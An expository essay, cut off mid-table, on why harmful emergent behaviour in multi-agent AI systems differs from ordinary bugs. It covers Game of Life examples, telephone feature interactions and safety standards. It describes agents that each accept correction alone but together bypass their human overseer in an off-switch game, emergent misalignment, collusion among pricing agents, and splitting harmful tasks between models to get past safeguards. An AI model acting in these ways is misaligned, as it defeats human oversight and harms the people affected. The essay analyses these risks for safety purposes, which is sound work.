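# Unanticipated Emergent Behaviour in Open-Ended AI Systems, and Why It Is Not Simply a Bug

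## What emergence, open-ended AI and a bug mean

Unanticipated emergent behaviour in AI is behaviour that nobody designed or asked for, and that arises from interactions among a system's parts and with their surroundings. Some of it is harmless and some is useful. The harmful kind poses a practical problem because engineers normally find and repair the broken part when software goes wrong, but in some AI systems every part may be working as its makers intended. Whether such behaviour is really different from an ordinary software bug, or just an unfamiliar kind of bug, depends a good deal on what "emergent", "open-ended" and "bug" mean. All three terms have histories outside AI, in physics, philosophy, the study of artificial life and reliability engineering, and people who write about AI often use them loosely.

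### Agents and systems of agents

An agent is an AI system that takes actions in pursuit of a task. Many current agents contain a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next in a passage. On its own, a language model only produces text. A language-model agent adds software that turns some of that text into actions, such as running a program, opening a web page or sending an email. The software returns the result of each action to the model as text, the model responds with more text, and the loop continues until the task ends or someone stops it. Other agents contain no language model. One much older kind is a program that sets an online shop's prices based on what rival shops charge.

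A multi-agent system consists of several agents whose actions affect one another, whether or not anyone intended them to. A company may build such a system on purpose, with one agent planning the work and others carrying it out. Two competing shops' pricing programs also form a multi-agent system if they read each other's prices off public web pages, even though nobody designed that system or has the authority to switch it off as a whole. Learning adds a further difficulty because each agent is part of the others' surroundings. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) point out in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* that the best strategy for each agent then changes as the others adapt.

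### Emergence

Emergent behaviour is behaviour of a whole system that arises from the interaction of its parts and that no part shows alone. Much of the modern discussion goes back to *More Is Different*, a short essay by the physicist Anderson (1972). Anderson accepted that all ordinary matter obeys the same few fundamental laws, but he rejected the inference, drawn by many of his colleagues, that someone who knows those laws can work out everything else from them. Being able to break a thing down into simple components does not guarantee that anyone could have predicted it from those components.

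Anderson's main example begins with ammonia, a molecule shaped like a pyramid, with one nitrogen atom above a triangle of three hydrogens. The laws of quantum mechanics favour neither side of the triangle, and the nitrogen atom passes through to the other side and back about thirty billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide has the same shape and twice the weight, and flips at a tenth of that rate. Chemists had observed no flipping at a measurable rate in phosphorus trifluoride, which is much heavier. A sugar molecule of about forty atoms, made by a living organism, spirals in one direction and never flips. The same laws apply to all four molecules and favour neither direction, but a chemist who studies sugar has to treat the direction of its spiral as a fixed fact. Anderson also mentions superconductivity, the loss of electrical resistance in some very cold materials. Physicists took thirty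 years to explain it after they had every fundamental law they needed.

Anderson's essay argues from cases and offers no test for emergence, but the philosopher Mark Bedau proposed one in *Weak Emergence* (1997). He considers a system of many small parts whose states change over time according to a rule, the microdynamic. The system also has large-scale properties, which consist of nothing but the states of the parts. Such a property is weakly emergent if it can be derived from the microdynamic and the "external conditions", but only by simulation, that is, by applying the rule step by step. The external conditions include the starting arrangement. In an open system, which things can enter and leave, they also include whatever comes in from outside, so the accuracy of a simulation depends on how well one knows what will enter.

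Bedau means this as a claim about the world, not about human ignorance. Even a calculator of unlimited power would have to run the simulation, though it would do so faster than a person could. *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, a later paper that defends a metaphysical reading of Bedau, reports an objection by the philosopher Wilson (2013) that a definition based on what can be derived describes only the state of our knowledge. This dispute matters little to someone deciding whether a system is safe to release, because on either view they have to run the system to see the behaviour and can't learn it from the code of the parts.

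### A worked example: the Game of Life

The Game of Life, which the Cambridge mathematician John Conway devised, shows all this in a system small enough to check by hand. It has no players. It takes place on a grid of square cells, each either "alive" or "dead", and time advances in steps. Every cell has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. At each step the same rule applies to every cell at once:

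- A dead cell becomes alive if exactly three of its neighbours were alive.
- A living cell stays alive if two or three of its neighbours were alive, and otherwise dies.

Now take the five-cell pattern that enthusiasts call a glider, on an otherwise empty grid (X marks a living cell):

```
step 0     step 1     step 2     step 3     step 4

. X . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . X .    X . X .    . . X .    . X . .    . . X .
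X X X .    . X X .    X . X .    . . X X    . . . X
. . . .    . X . .    . X X .    . X X .    . X X X
```

In the first step, the cell at the top and the cell at the left end of the row of three die because each has only one living neighbour. The other three living cells survive. The dead cell at the left of the second row and the one below the middle of the row of three come alive because each has exactly three living neighbours. The same rules produce each later grid. At step 4 the original shape is back, one cell lower and one cell further right, and the cycle repeats.

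A glider travels diagonally at one cell every four steps, although the rule includes nothing about movement and the cells themselves stay in place, switching on and off. Knowing the glider's speed is useful because it lets someone predict, without working through each step, that an undisturbed glider will be a thousand cells further along the diagonal after 4,000 steps.

This shortcut means that a lone glider does not really meet Bedau's definition, a problem that popular accounts tend to skip. The glider shows a behaviour that no single cell has, but once someone has traced its four steps, nobody needs a simulation to predict its future. Bedau therefore uses another five-cell pattern, the R pentomino, which changes irregularly, leaves debris and emits gliders. As far as anyone knew, the only way to find out whether it would grow for ever was to run it. It settles down after 1,103 steps,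 in a region of 51 by 109 cells. No general method can determine, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever settle. This follows from a classic theorem about computers, the undecidability of the halting problem, because gliders and the patterns that emit or absorb them can serve as the components of a general-purpose computer inside the game.

Rougher predictions are still possible. Someone who runs many random starting patterns will find that most of them soon produce a glider, and can measure how often. Bedau treats such a frequency as a small law of the game that people can establish by observation even though nobody can derive it. Tests of AI agents often give the same kind of knowledge, a rate over many runs, which holds only as long as new runs resemble the old ones.

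Bedau's other example is closer to an agent than Conway's cells, which are much simpler and never learn. The physicist Norman Packard built a simulated world of simple creatures that search for food, with genes that govern how each one responds to what is nearby. Creatures that find enough food reproduce, and their genes mutate. Because the creatures eat the food and bump into one another, each one's surroundings depend partly on the strategies of the others, so what counts as a good strategy keeps changing. In one version, each creature also carried a gene for its own mutation rate. Natural selection brought the rates down until they clustered between about one in a thousand and one in a hundred, a range in which the population had done well in earlier runs. At step 333,333 of one run, the experimenters scrambled every creature's strategy. The average mutation rate rose sharply, although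 no line of the program raises mutation rates in a crisis. The population became good at finding food again, and the rate came back down.

### What strong emergence would add

Some philosophers defend a stronger notion of emergence. In Timothy O'Connor's 1994 account, which Bedau criticises, a strongly emergent property belongs to the whole and directly influences the parts in a way that is not just the sum of the parts' own workings. If a group of AI agents had such a property, a perfect simulation built from the rules of each agent would get the group's behaviour wrong. Bedau grants that this is logically possible but finds it "uncomfortably like magic". He also notes that defenders of strong emergence kept citing work by the same two authors, Polanyi and Sperry, that was already about twenty-five years old, a sign that the idea was not scientifically productive.

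Harmful behaviour in AI systems does not depend on strong emergence. Each agent is a program, and its code, its inputs and some random draws determine what it does. With a complete record of all three, an investigator could in principle replay an entire episode, but nobody has that record before the episode happens.

### Other uses of "emergent" in AI

The word "emergent" is also used for some abilities of individual models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict it. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, give the example of three-digit addition, where a model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8% and one with 175 billion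 scored 80%. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that such jumps may come from all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for an answer that is nearly right. With smoother measures, some of the jumps turned into steady improvement. But *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found tipping points even with smooth measures, once models reached a certain level of skill at predicting text. Krakauer and colleagues think an ability should not be called emergent just because it is sudden or surprising. They ask for evidence that the model's internals have reorganised in a way that allows a simpler description of what it does. This debate is about what one model can do compared with a smaller one, whereas emergence through interaction can happen even when none of the agents has gained a new ability.

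"Emergent misalignment" is a different phenomenon. Misalignment is a lasting tendency of a model to act against what its developers or users intend. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that further training on a narrow set of insecure computer code could make a model give misaligned answers to open-ended questions about other subjects, such as power and harm. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes later work that produced the same effect in three families of models with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the resulting misalignment as broad but uneven across questions. The change occurs inside one model, so a tester can find it by questioning that model alone. A model changed in this way may also become an agent in a larger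 system, where both kinds of problem are possible at once.

### Open-ended systems and open environments

"Open" also does double duty. It can describe what a system produces, or it can describe where the system operates.

Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind define open-endedness relative to an observer. A system is open-ended if it produces a series of artifacts, such as designs, programs, strategies or behaviours, that the observer finds both novel and learnable. The series is novel if, however much the observer has learned so far, artifacts that are harder to predict still lie ahead. It is learnable if studying more of it makes the observer better at predicting what comes next. A television showing random static soon stops being novel, because once the observer has learned that it is static, there is nothing further to learn. If someone keeps switching the set to a new, arbitrary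 kind of noise, each switch is a surprise, but the series is not learnable, because the earlier channels do not help the observer predict the later ones.

The definition makes open-endedness relative to the observer. For example, a system that keeps designing new aircraft is open-ended for a student of aerospace engineering. It is not open-ended for a mouse, which cannot learn from the designs, or for an alien who knows far more about flight and finds nothing new in them. The time span also matters. An agent called AdA, which learned to solve tasks in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion possible task variants, kept acquiring skills that a human observer would find new, but the novelty began to level off after about a month of training. A property that depends on the observer can still help in judging safety, because the observers who matter there are the people responsible for the system,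 and it is reasonable to ask whether they can keep up with what it produces.

An open environment is one whose contents, participants and rules the designer has not fixed in advance. Markets and the live internet are open environments, and so is an email inbox, because anyone can write to it.

A system can be open-ended in a closed environment. Hughes and colleagues cite AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go. The board and rules never changed during its training, yet it kept finding strategies that experts had not foreseen and could learn from, and then found new ones that beat players who had studied the old ones. An automatic out-of-office reply works in an open environment, because its designer can't know who will write or what about, but it is not open-ended, because it sends the same message every time. Two such programs can still cause trouble by repeatedly replying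 to each other.

Language-model agents are harder to classify. Hughes and colleagues argue that a model trained once on a fixed body of data is not open-ended, at least for an observer who could learn to predict that data. They concede that the argument weakens when developers retrain a model on the results of its own interactions, or when new material keeps entering the text it works from. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on the safety of open-ended agents, adopt the same definition but treat open-endedness as a matter of degree. They place agents that keep long-term memories or alter themselves between static models and fully open-ended systems, which seems sensible. In practice, the two sorts of openness also tend to occur together, since the internet gives an agent a huge and growing supply of tasks. Hughes and colleagues suggest it as a place for open-ended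 systems to learn for that reason.

### Faults, errors, failures and bugs

Engineers who study reliability use more precise terms than "bug". *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the judged or supposed cause of an error. "Bug" is an everyday word for one class of faults.

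Suppose a programmer writes software for a car-hire firm and forgets about leap years. The mistake in the code is a fault. It lies dormant until somebody keeps a car over 29 February and the program computes the wrong number of days. The wrong number in the program's memory is an error. The error leads to a failure if the wrong bill goes out to the customer, but not if a later check corrects the number first. When the customer's accounting software takes in the wrong bill, the hire firm's failure becomes an external fault for that software and may cause further errors there. The same happens within a single system, where the failure of one component is a fault for the larger system that contains it.

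A harmful behaviour may be rare, surprising or difficult to repeat, but that is no evidence that it is emergent, because bugs can be like this too. According to Avižienis and colleagues, most of the faults that remain in large, complex software after testing are "elusive", meaning that they become active only under rare combinations of internal state and outside requests, and engineers can find them very hard to reproduce.

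The word "correct" is the awkward part of the scheme, because Avižienis and colleagues measure failure against what people intend the system to do, not only against its specification. A program may meet its specification exactly and still do something its users find unacceptable. The fault is then an omission or error in the specification, which people may recognise only after the damage is done. Avižienis and colleagues accept that this can make failures "subjective and disputable". They also expected some future problems to arrive as "so-called 'emergent properties'", as systems outgrew their builders' ability to comprehend them, and gave as their example HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

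Taken this broadly, "fault" can cover almost any unwelcome result, since someone can nearly always say afterwards that the specification should have ruled it out. "Bug" is more useful in a narrower sense, as a defect that makes a part depart from its specification, which is the written or implied statement of what the part is supposed to do. The leap-year mistake is a bug because everyone understood that the program should count days correctly. Each of the two competing shops' pricing programs has a specification that its owner can check it against, but the pair has none, because nobody wrote down, or had any reason to write down, what the two programs were supposed to do together.

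## Why correct parts can make a harmful whole

Two shops' pricing programs can keep prices high between them while each does exactly what its owner bought it to do. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, explain collusion among language-model agents in the same way: each agent succeeds at its assigned goal, and none of the goals takes account of the market as a whole. The argument that this kind of harm is not a bug has three steps:

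1. Repairing a bug means making a part meet its specification again.
2. Some harmful behaviour occurs while every part meets its specification.
3. For that behaviour, there is no part whose repair would remove it.

The third step follows from the other two, so the argument depends on whether the second is true. The argument allows that changing or removing a part can usually stop the behaviour. If one shop goes back to setting prices by hand, for example, the problem disappears. But the shop has then given up a program that worked as specified, and searching that program for defects would not have led anyone to give it up.

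### Telephone features that work alone and conflict together

Long before language-model agents, telephone engineers had a large collection of cases that fit the second step. Computer-controlled switches arrived in the 1960s and let phone companies sell optional extras, called features. *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* (Zave, 1999) defines a feature interaction as any way one feature modifies or influences another in determining what the whole system does.

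Call waiting and call forwarding are a standard example. When a second call arrives while a customer is on the phone, call waiting plays a tone and lets the customer change over to the new caller, while one common form of call forwarding sends the call to another number. Each feature works well alone, but if a customer has both, the telephone switch cannot follow both rules. Neither program contains a mistake. No single choice is right for everyone, since some customers would rather hear the tone and others would rather have a colleague take the call.

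Zave describes a way to settle such conflicts. Engineers give each feature that handles busy lines a priority, and the switch applies only the highest-ranking feature whose conditions hold. A lower-ranking feature does nothing, even if its own description says it should act. Zave calls this interaction intentional and desirable because it lets engineers add a new feature without rewriting the old ones. Interactions are not inherently harmful, and Zave complains that most of the research literature assumes they are.

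Some of Zave's other examples come closer to crossing an ethical limit. In one, Bob corresponds with Alice under an anonymous email address, and a remailing service forwards her messages to his real one. He goes on holiday and turns on an automatic reply. Alice's next message triggers a reply from his real address, which reveals who he is, even though the remailer and the automatic reply both worked as intended. In another example, Carol has blocked calls from Alice, and Alice calls Bob, who is forwarding his calls to Carol. The forwarding feature replaces Alice's number with Bob's because Bob is considered responsible for that leg of the call, so the block doesn't stop the call and Carol's phone rings.

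Two copies of the same program can also block each other. A feature named Call ASAP waits until both people's phones are free, rings its own subscriber and then rings the other person. If any step fails, it tries again shortly after. Suppose Alice and Bob both use it to reach each other while Alice is on another call. When that call ends, both copies start at about the same time and neither can complete both of its calls. A single copy would have connected them, but the two keep retrying at about the same time and failing, even though both phones are free between attempts.

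Many of these interactions can be found without running the system, so they are not weakly emergent in Bedau's sense. In *Towards Automated Detection of Feature Interactions*, Braithwaite and Atlee wrote out each feature as a table of its responses to each event in every state. They then designed algorithms that compare the tables to detect conflicts over control of a call, information such as the caller's number, and shared equipment, as well as violations of conditions that a feature is meant to keep true. A harmful whole with correct parts may therefore be predictable, provided that someone has all the specifications and thinks to compare them. But Braithwaite and Atlee report that the industry had built thousands of features, too many for people to compare in every combination. Even one thousand features make 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three.

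### How safety engineers treat the distinction

The car industry has separate standards for hazards caused by malfunctions and hazards that arise without one. ISO 26262, first published in 2011, covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, such as a short circuit that makes a car brake on an empty road. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the second kind. A car's camera and software may work exactly as designed, yet the car may fail to brake for a lorry lying on its side because nobody designed the system to recognise one. The standard's term for this is a functional insufficiency, which can lie in the specification or in what the technology can do. Engineers who follow ISO 21448 sort driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether they are already known, then use simulations and road tests to look for unknown hazardous ones. The standard mostly concerns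 one vehicle and its surroundings, so it is more useful as a precedent for separating the two kinds of hazard than as a guide to groups of agents.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, treats safety as a property of the whole system in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). On this view, nobody can tell whether a component is safe without knowing what it will be connected to, and reliable components do not guarantee a safe system. One of Leveson's examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in December 1999. The most likely explanation is that the lander's legs unfolded during the descent and the jolt produced brief signals in the touchdown sensors. The software treated these signals as a landing and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. Leveson argues that the legs and the software both performed as specified, but the designers had not accounted for the interaction between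 them. To prevent such accidents, Leveson recommends that designers and managers work out which constraints the whole system must respect and then control the interactions that could violate them.

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are to be expected in systems with two characteristics. First, the parts can interact in ways that operators do not foresee and cannot immediately understand. Second, the parts are tightly coupled, so trouble in one spreads quickly and leaves little time or slack for anyone to intervene. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, though they may be rare.

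The accidents Perrow describes mostly begin with parts that fail, although people often cite him to support the claim that accidents happen with every part working. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve stuck open, and a light on the control panel showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. The operators misread the state of the reactor and cut back the emergency cooling. Each failure was small and repairable. Perrow argues that such a plant has so many possible combinations of small failures that repairing the ones behind the last accident does little to prevent the next. This claim is weaker than the second step of the argument, but it may be more useful in practice, because large systems nearly always contain some defects.

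### Agents that accept correction alone but not together

AI safety researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that a group of corrigible agents is not always corrigible.

Their proof extends the single-agent model in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017). The agent can act at once, wait for a person to approve or block the action, or switch itself off. The person knows how much the action is worth to them, but the agent is unsure. The agent has reason to wait because the person will usually block a harmful action and allow a useful one. An agent that is certain of the action's value gains nothing from this check, and loses whenever the person blocks a useful action by mistake.

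Agrawal and colleagues work out where the boundary lies if the agent's beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The number β measures how erratic the person's choices are. The agent is willing to wait if

|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β

The agent is thus more willing to wait when it is more uncertain, and less willing when its overseer is more erratic. If σ² and β are both 1, the agent waits when μ is between −0.5 and 0.5. If μ is higher, the agent acts without asking, and if μ is lower, it switches itself off.

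In the worked example, a firm is considering two advertising campaigns. A different agent controls each campaign, and one marketing manager oversees both. If both campaigns run, they split the budget 40/60, so the combined value is 0.4 times the first campaign's value plus 0.6 times the second's. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, with σ² and β again equal to 1. The table gives the value each agent expects from every combination of choices, with the first agent's figure listed first.

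| | Second agent acts | Second agent waits | Second agent is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First agent acts** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **First agent waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **First agent is off** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If the second agent is off, the first prefers waiting (0.49) to acting (0.48), and the second has the same preference when the first is off. Each agent is therefore corrigible by itself, though only narrowly. Suppose both are on and both intend to wait. The first agent expects 0.39 from waiting but 0.41 from acting, so it acts. The second agent then expects 0.03 from waiting and 0.10 from acting, so it acts too. Neither can do better by changing only its own choice, so this outcome is a Nash equilibrium, the only one in the table. Both agents have bypassed the manager, and each expects less than if both had waited.

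This happens because an agent that waits lets the manager run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money. Once the second campaign is running, the first agent's choice affects only the difference its own campaign would make, which is 0.4 times the gap between the two campaigns' values. The agent expects this difference to be 0.384, which is less than 0.48, but its variance is only 0.32. The formula's limit for waiting therefore falls from 0.5 to 0.16, and the expected difference is well above it.

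Agrawal and colleagues prove an exception for cases where the value of doing both actions is the sum of their separate values. The group is then corrigible exactly when each member is. But small departures from that sum can break this equivalence. An agent that expects 0.4 from its own action is corrigible alone, but a fixed bonus of 0.15 when both agents act raises this to 0.55, which is over the limit. An earlier version of the paper used a different example, with cyber-defence agents belonging to two rival nations. Both agents waiting is a stable outcome worth 6 to each, but both acting is also stable and worth only 3 to each, so the result depends on what each agent expects the other to do.

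These results come from a simple model in which two agents choose at the same moment, cannot communicate and know each other's beliefs. They defer to the manager only because they calculate that doing so leads to a better outcome, whereas an agent with a fixed rule to wait would keep waiting whatever the others did. Real agents might be closer to either description. Still, the proof shows that a group will not necessarily accept correction just because every member did so when tested alone.

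### Goals and abilities that no member has

A group can have a dangerous property that its members lack. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, William Anderson (2026) describes safety as often "non-compositional", meaning that facts about the members are not enough to establish facts about the group. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) warned in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that groups of agents could develop "dangerous capabilities or goals that cannot be ascribed to any individual".

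Hammond and colleagues illustrate how a group can gain a capability that its parts lack with three narrow AI tools: one that plans research, one that predicts the properties of molecules and one that synthesises chemicals. Connected in a loop that proposes, tests and revises, they might design dangerous compounds that none of them could have designed alone. For goals, Hammond and colleagues follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett and ascribe a goal to something only if doing so helps to predict it, so a group can have a goal without having a mind or a shared plan. For example, we can predict a termite colony's behaviour quite well by thinking of it as aiming to build a mound, although it is not much use to think of a single termite that way. Similarly, a group of moderation programs on a social network might gradually shift users' political views in one direction, although each program is only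 meant to filter out unwanted posts or keep people on the site.

There is better evidence for collective abilities than for collective goals. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Jones and colleagues split up harmful tasks, giving the difficult but innocent-looking parts to a capable model with strict safeguards and the easy but plainly harmful parts to a weaker model with few. When the task was to produce vulnerable code, neither model succeeded more than 3% of the time alone, but together they succeeded 43% of the time. Hammond and colleagues class this as an accumulation of abilities rather than emergence, and a person had to divide up the work. They call their discussion of collective goals and abilities "quite speculative", and in early 2025 they knew of no case in which advanced agents had formed a collective agent that posed an obvious risk. Anderson believes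 that the incidents of 2026 confirmed the warnings. A group can still be more dangerous than its members without having a goal of its own, as in the case of the advertising agents.

### Is a missing specification just another bug?

An engineer might answer that when two correct parts do harm together, the design has a bug, because someone should have specified how the parts were to behave together. Avižienis and colleagues would count that omission as a fault. In many cases this is right. Engineers did write a rule for customers with both call waiting and call forwarding. The Polar Lander's designers could have required the software to discard any touchdown signal from before the final approach, since the information they needed was available inside the project.

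This answer works less well when nobody has all the information. Braithwaite and Atlee point out that outside developers of new telephone features are unlikely to know the base system and its existing features well. The owner of a pricing program usually knows even less about a competitor's program, and has no authority to change it. A very general requirement, such as "cause no harm to customers", would technically cover the case, but it is too vague for the programmer to check a design against.

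People may also disagree about what the specification should require, or may want different things at different times. In another of Zave's examples, Alice forwards her calls to Bob, who forwards his to Carol. If Alice is on holiday and Bob, her secretary, is near Carol's phone, a call for Alice should continue to Carol. If Bob is on holiday and Alice is borrowing his office, the call should stop at Bob's phone, because forwarding it to Carol, who is Bob's secretary, would keep it from reaching Alice. The forwarding settings are the same in both situations, so a rule based on the settings alone will get one of them wrong.

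The objection therefore holds wherever someone could have written the missing requirement in advance, in a form others could check, and had enough control over the parts to enforce it. This rules out many supposed cases of emergent harm, including some of the best-known ones from engineering. In most of the remaining cases, the parts have different owners or keep changing.

### Are these ordinary integration faults?

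Engineers have long known that parts that pass their own tests can fail when connected, and they routinely test for this. Zave lists "software bugs" among the results of feature interaction, alongside runaway complexity and cost overruns. It is reasonable to ask whether "emergent behaviour" is just a grander name for something familiar.

Some failures that arise only when parts interact are still bugs in the narrow sense. NASA lost another spacecraft, the Mars Climate Orbiter, less than three months before the Polar Lander. A ground program supplied another with thruster data in pound-force seconds, although the interface specification required newton-seconds. The harm appeared only when the two programs worked together, but one of them had violated a written specification, and correcting the units would have permanently fixed the problem.

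However, integration testing requires someone who can assemble the parts before release and who knows what the assembled system should do. Even telephone companies, which had both advantages, struggled. Dagstuhl's *Feature Interactions* (2014), a research seminar announcement, describes the problem as "a major threat to modularity", the practice of building and understanding a system one piece at a time. *Feature Interaction*, a review by Calder, Kolberg and colleagues, identifies on-line techniques, which deal with conflicts while the network is running, as one of the field's three main lines of research.

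The two shops have no integrator. Their programs first run together when both shops are open for business, and if the programs learn, a test today may be a poor guide to how they behave next month. The mechanism is the same as in an integration fault, but the usual remedy is unavailable, which seems a good enough reason to keep the cases apart when deciding how to manage a system.

### Does talk of emergence hide human choices?

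In the commentary *What Is Emerging in Artificial Intelligence Systems?*, the legal scholar Kim (2024) argues that the way people use the word "emergence" makes AI seem mysterious and encourages the idea that a system has acquired a mind of its own. A neural network's output is fully determined by numbers and the rules for combining them. Its ability to make predictions is emergent only in the weak sense, much as a building provides shelter although a single brick does not. To Kim, ascribing agency or personality to such a system is as bizarre as personifying crystal growth. Kim wants lawyers to ask how the law should deal with human causes that are increasingly dispersed and distant from the outcome, rather than look for agency inside the machine.

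Most of this is compatible with the argument from correct parts, which needs only weak emergence. Kim also writes about single networks and says little about agents that affect one another. The criticism does apply to anyone who calls a harmful outcome emergent and inquires no further. People chose to deploy each agent, connect it to others and leave it running.

Kim's advice can be more specific for a group of agents, because people often choose the rules by which the agents interact. Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Microphysics*, argue that an individually harmless agent can take part in a harmful group process, such as the spread of a false belief. They list features of the setting that designers can alter, including who can send messages to whom, which outputs other agents can see, whether agents decide in turn or all at once, and how much they remember. They propose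 varying these features one at a time to find out which produce the harm. If changing a feature prevents the harm, the person who set that feature had some control over the outcome, even though every agent met its specification. This approach is harder to apply in an open market, where no single person sets all the rules, but platforms and regulators set some of them.

### Four questions for telling the cases apart

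Since the objections succeed in some cases and not in others, it is more useful to ask several questions about a particular failure than to look for a single dividing line. Four are enough for most purposes:

1. **Did a part depart from its specification?** If so, there is at least one bug, though there may be more to the failure than that.
2. **Does the behaviour appear when the parts run alone?** If it does, testers can find it by examining one part. For a single agent that uses tools or the internet, running alone means running without them.
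3. **Does repairing the triggering defect remove the tendency, or only that occurrence?** This is the question that Perrow's work raises. To answer it, someone has to make the repair and then run the system under varied conditions, since repeating the original conditions would test only for the same accident.
4. **Could anyone have written a specification that ruled the behaviour out?** It has to be a specification that someone could have written beforehand, with the knowledge available at the time, and that was definite enough to check. Hindsight makes this the easiest of the four to answer wrongly.

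The table applies them to cases that have already come up.

| Case | A part departed from its specification? | Appears when parts run alone? | Effect of repairing the defect | Specification possible beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-hire program that ignores leap years | Yes | Yes | Removes the tendency | Yes |
| Mars Climate Orbiter | Yes | No | Removes the tendency | Yes, and it existed |
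| Three Mile Island, on Perrow's account | Yes, several did | No | Removes that occurrence | Not for every combination of failures |
| Mars Polar Lander, on Leveson's account | No | No | No defect to repair | Yes |
| Call waiting with call forwarding | No | No | No defect to repair | Yes, for this pair |
| Two advertising agents | No | No | No defect to repair | Yes, a fixed rule to wait |
| Two shops' pricing programs | No | No | No defect to repair | Not by either owner alone |

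The leap-year mistake is a plain bug, the pricing programs are the clearest case of harm that is not a bug, and most of the other cases fall somewhere in between. If a part has departed from its specification, it is worth repairing even if the tendency will remain. If someone could have written the missing specification, the organisation needs a better way to compare designs before release. If nobody could have written it, the people responsible have to watch the system as it runs and be able to limit or stop it.

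## Why an open environment makes crossed limits more likely

A specification for a whole system is hardest to write when its parts have different owners or keep changing, and both are normal in an open environment. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) sort deployments by how much governance the agents share. One organisation may govern every agent, or several may agree on shared rules, as the members of an online marketplace do. In an open environment, no shared authority vouches for the parties an agent deals with, and the agent's owner may not know who runs them or even whether they are AI systems.

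A limit here means an ethical or legal boundary that the people responsible for a system intend it to respect. The claim is that the same agent is more likely to cross a limit in an open environment than in a closed one. The arguments for this are mostly theoretical, and some are much stronger than others.

### Novelty and one-time safety checks

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues' position paper puts the two conditions for open-endedness, novelty and learnability, into mathematical form. Take three moments in order: t, u and v. Aᵤ is the artifact that the system produces at time u. Mₜ is the observer's predictive state at time t, which reflects everything the observer has learned from the artifacts so far. L(Mₜ, Aᵤ) is the loss, a measure of how badly an observer in that state predicts Aᵤ, and E is the average over chance. As Sheth and colleagues define it, a system is novel if

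for every t < u there is some v > u with E[L(Mₜ, Aᵤ)] < E[L(Mₜ, Aᵥ)]

and learnable if

for every t < u < v, E[L(Mₜ, Aᵥ)] > E[L(Mᵤ, Aᵥ)]

Suppose a reviewer studies only the first 100 programs that an agent writes. Novelty means that for any later program, there is an even later one that the reviewer would predict less well. For example, the reviewer might predict the 400th program less well than the 150th. Learnability means that a colleague who had studied the first 300 programs would predict the 400th better than the reviewer could.

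Safety needs two more symbols. The harm that an artifact does is h(Aᵤ), which is zero or more, and ε is the highest risk that people will accept. The estimated risk Rₜ(Aᵤ) is the harm that an observer in state Mₜ expects from Aᵤ. One-time certification fails if there are moments t < u < v with

Rₜ(Aᵤ) ≤ ε and Rₜ(Aᵥ) > ε

so that an earlier artifact is acceptable and a later one is not.

This formula defines a failure but does not prove that one will happen. A program that kept inventing melodies could be novel and learnable forever and never harm anyone. Sheth and colleagues accept that a parallel formula for alignment does not follow from novelty and learnability alone. Both risk estimates in the failure formula use what the observer knew at time t, so read literally, it describes someone who already expects the later artifact to be too risky. It leaves out the more worrying case, in which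 an artifact looks acceptable given what the observer knew at time t and then does harm.

The novelty condition implies only that open-ended systems are unpredictable to an observer who has stopped learning about them, which is weaker than Sheth and colleagues' conclusion that such systems are "intrinsically unpredictable". The learnability condition implies that an observer who keeps studying the system gets better at predicting it. Together, the two conditions are a reason to repeat safety reviews rather than give up on prediction. Reviewers still have to keep pace with the system, and Sheth and colleagues suggest limiting how much each new artifact may differ from the last, partly so that people can go on evaluating them.

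An agent that is not open-ended can run into the same difficulty, because an open environment exposes it to new things. Reid and colleagues cite work by the UK's AI Security Institute on public servers that offer tools to agents. The share of these servers showing signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. A developer who tested an agent with the tools available in early 2025 would have learned little about many of the tools it could encounter a year later.

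### Rare behaviour and heavy use

Suppose an agent does something seriously wrong once in every 100,000 uses on average. If p is that probability, n is the number of uses and each use is independent of the others, the probability of at least one such event is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Number of uses | Chance of at least one event | Average number of events |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 1% | 0.01 |
| 100,000 | about 63% | 1 |
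| 1,000,000 | over 99.99% | 10 |

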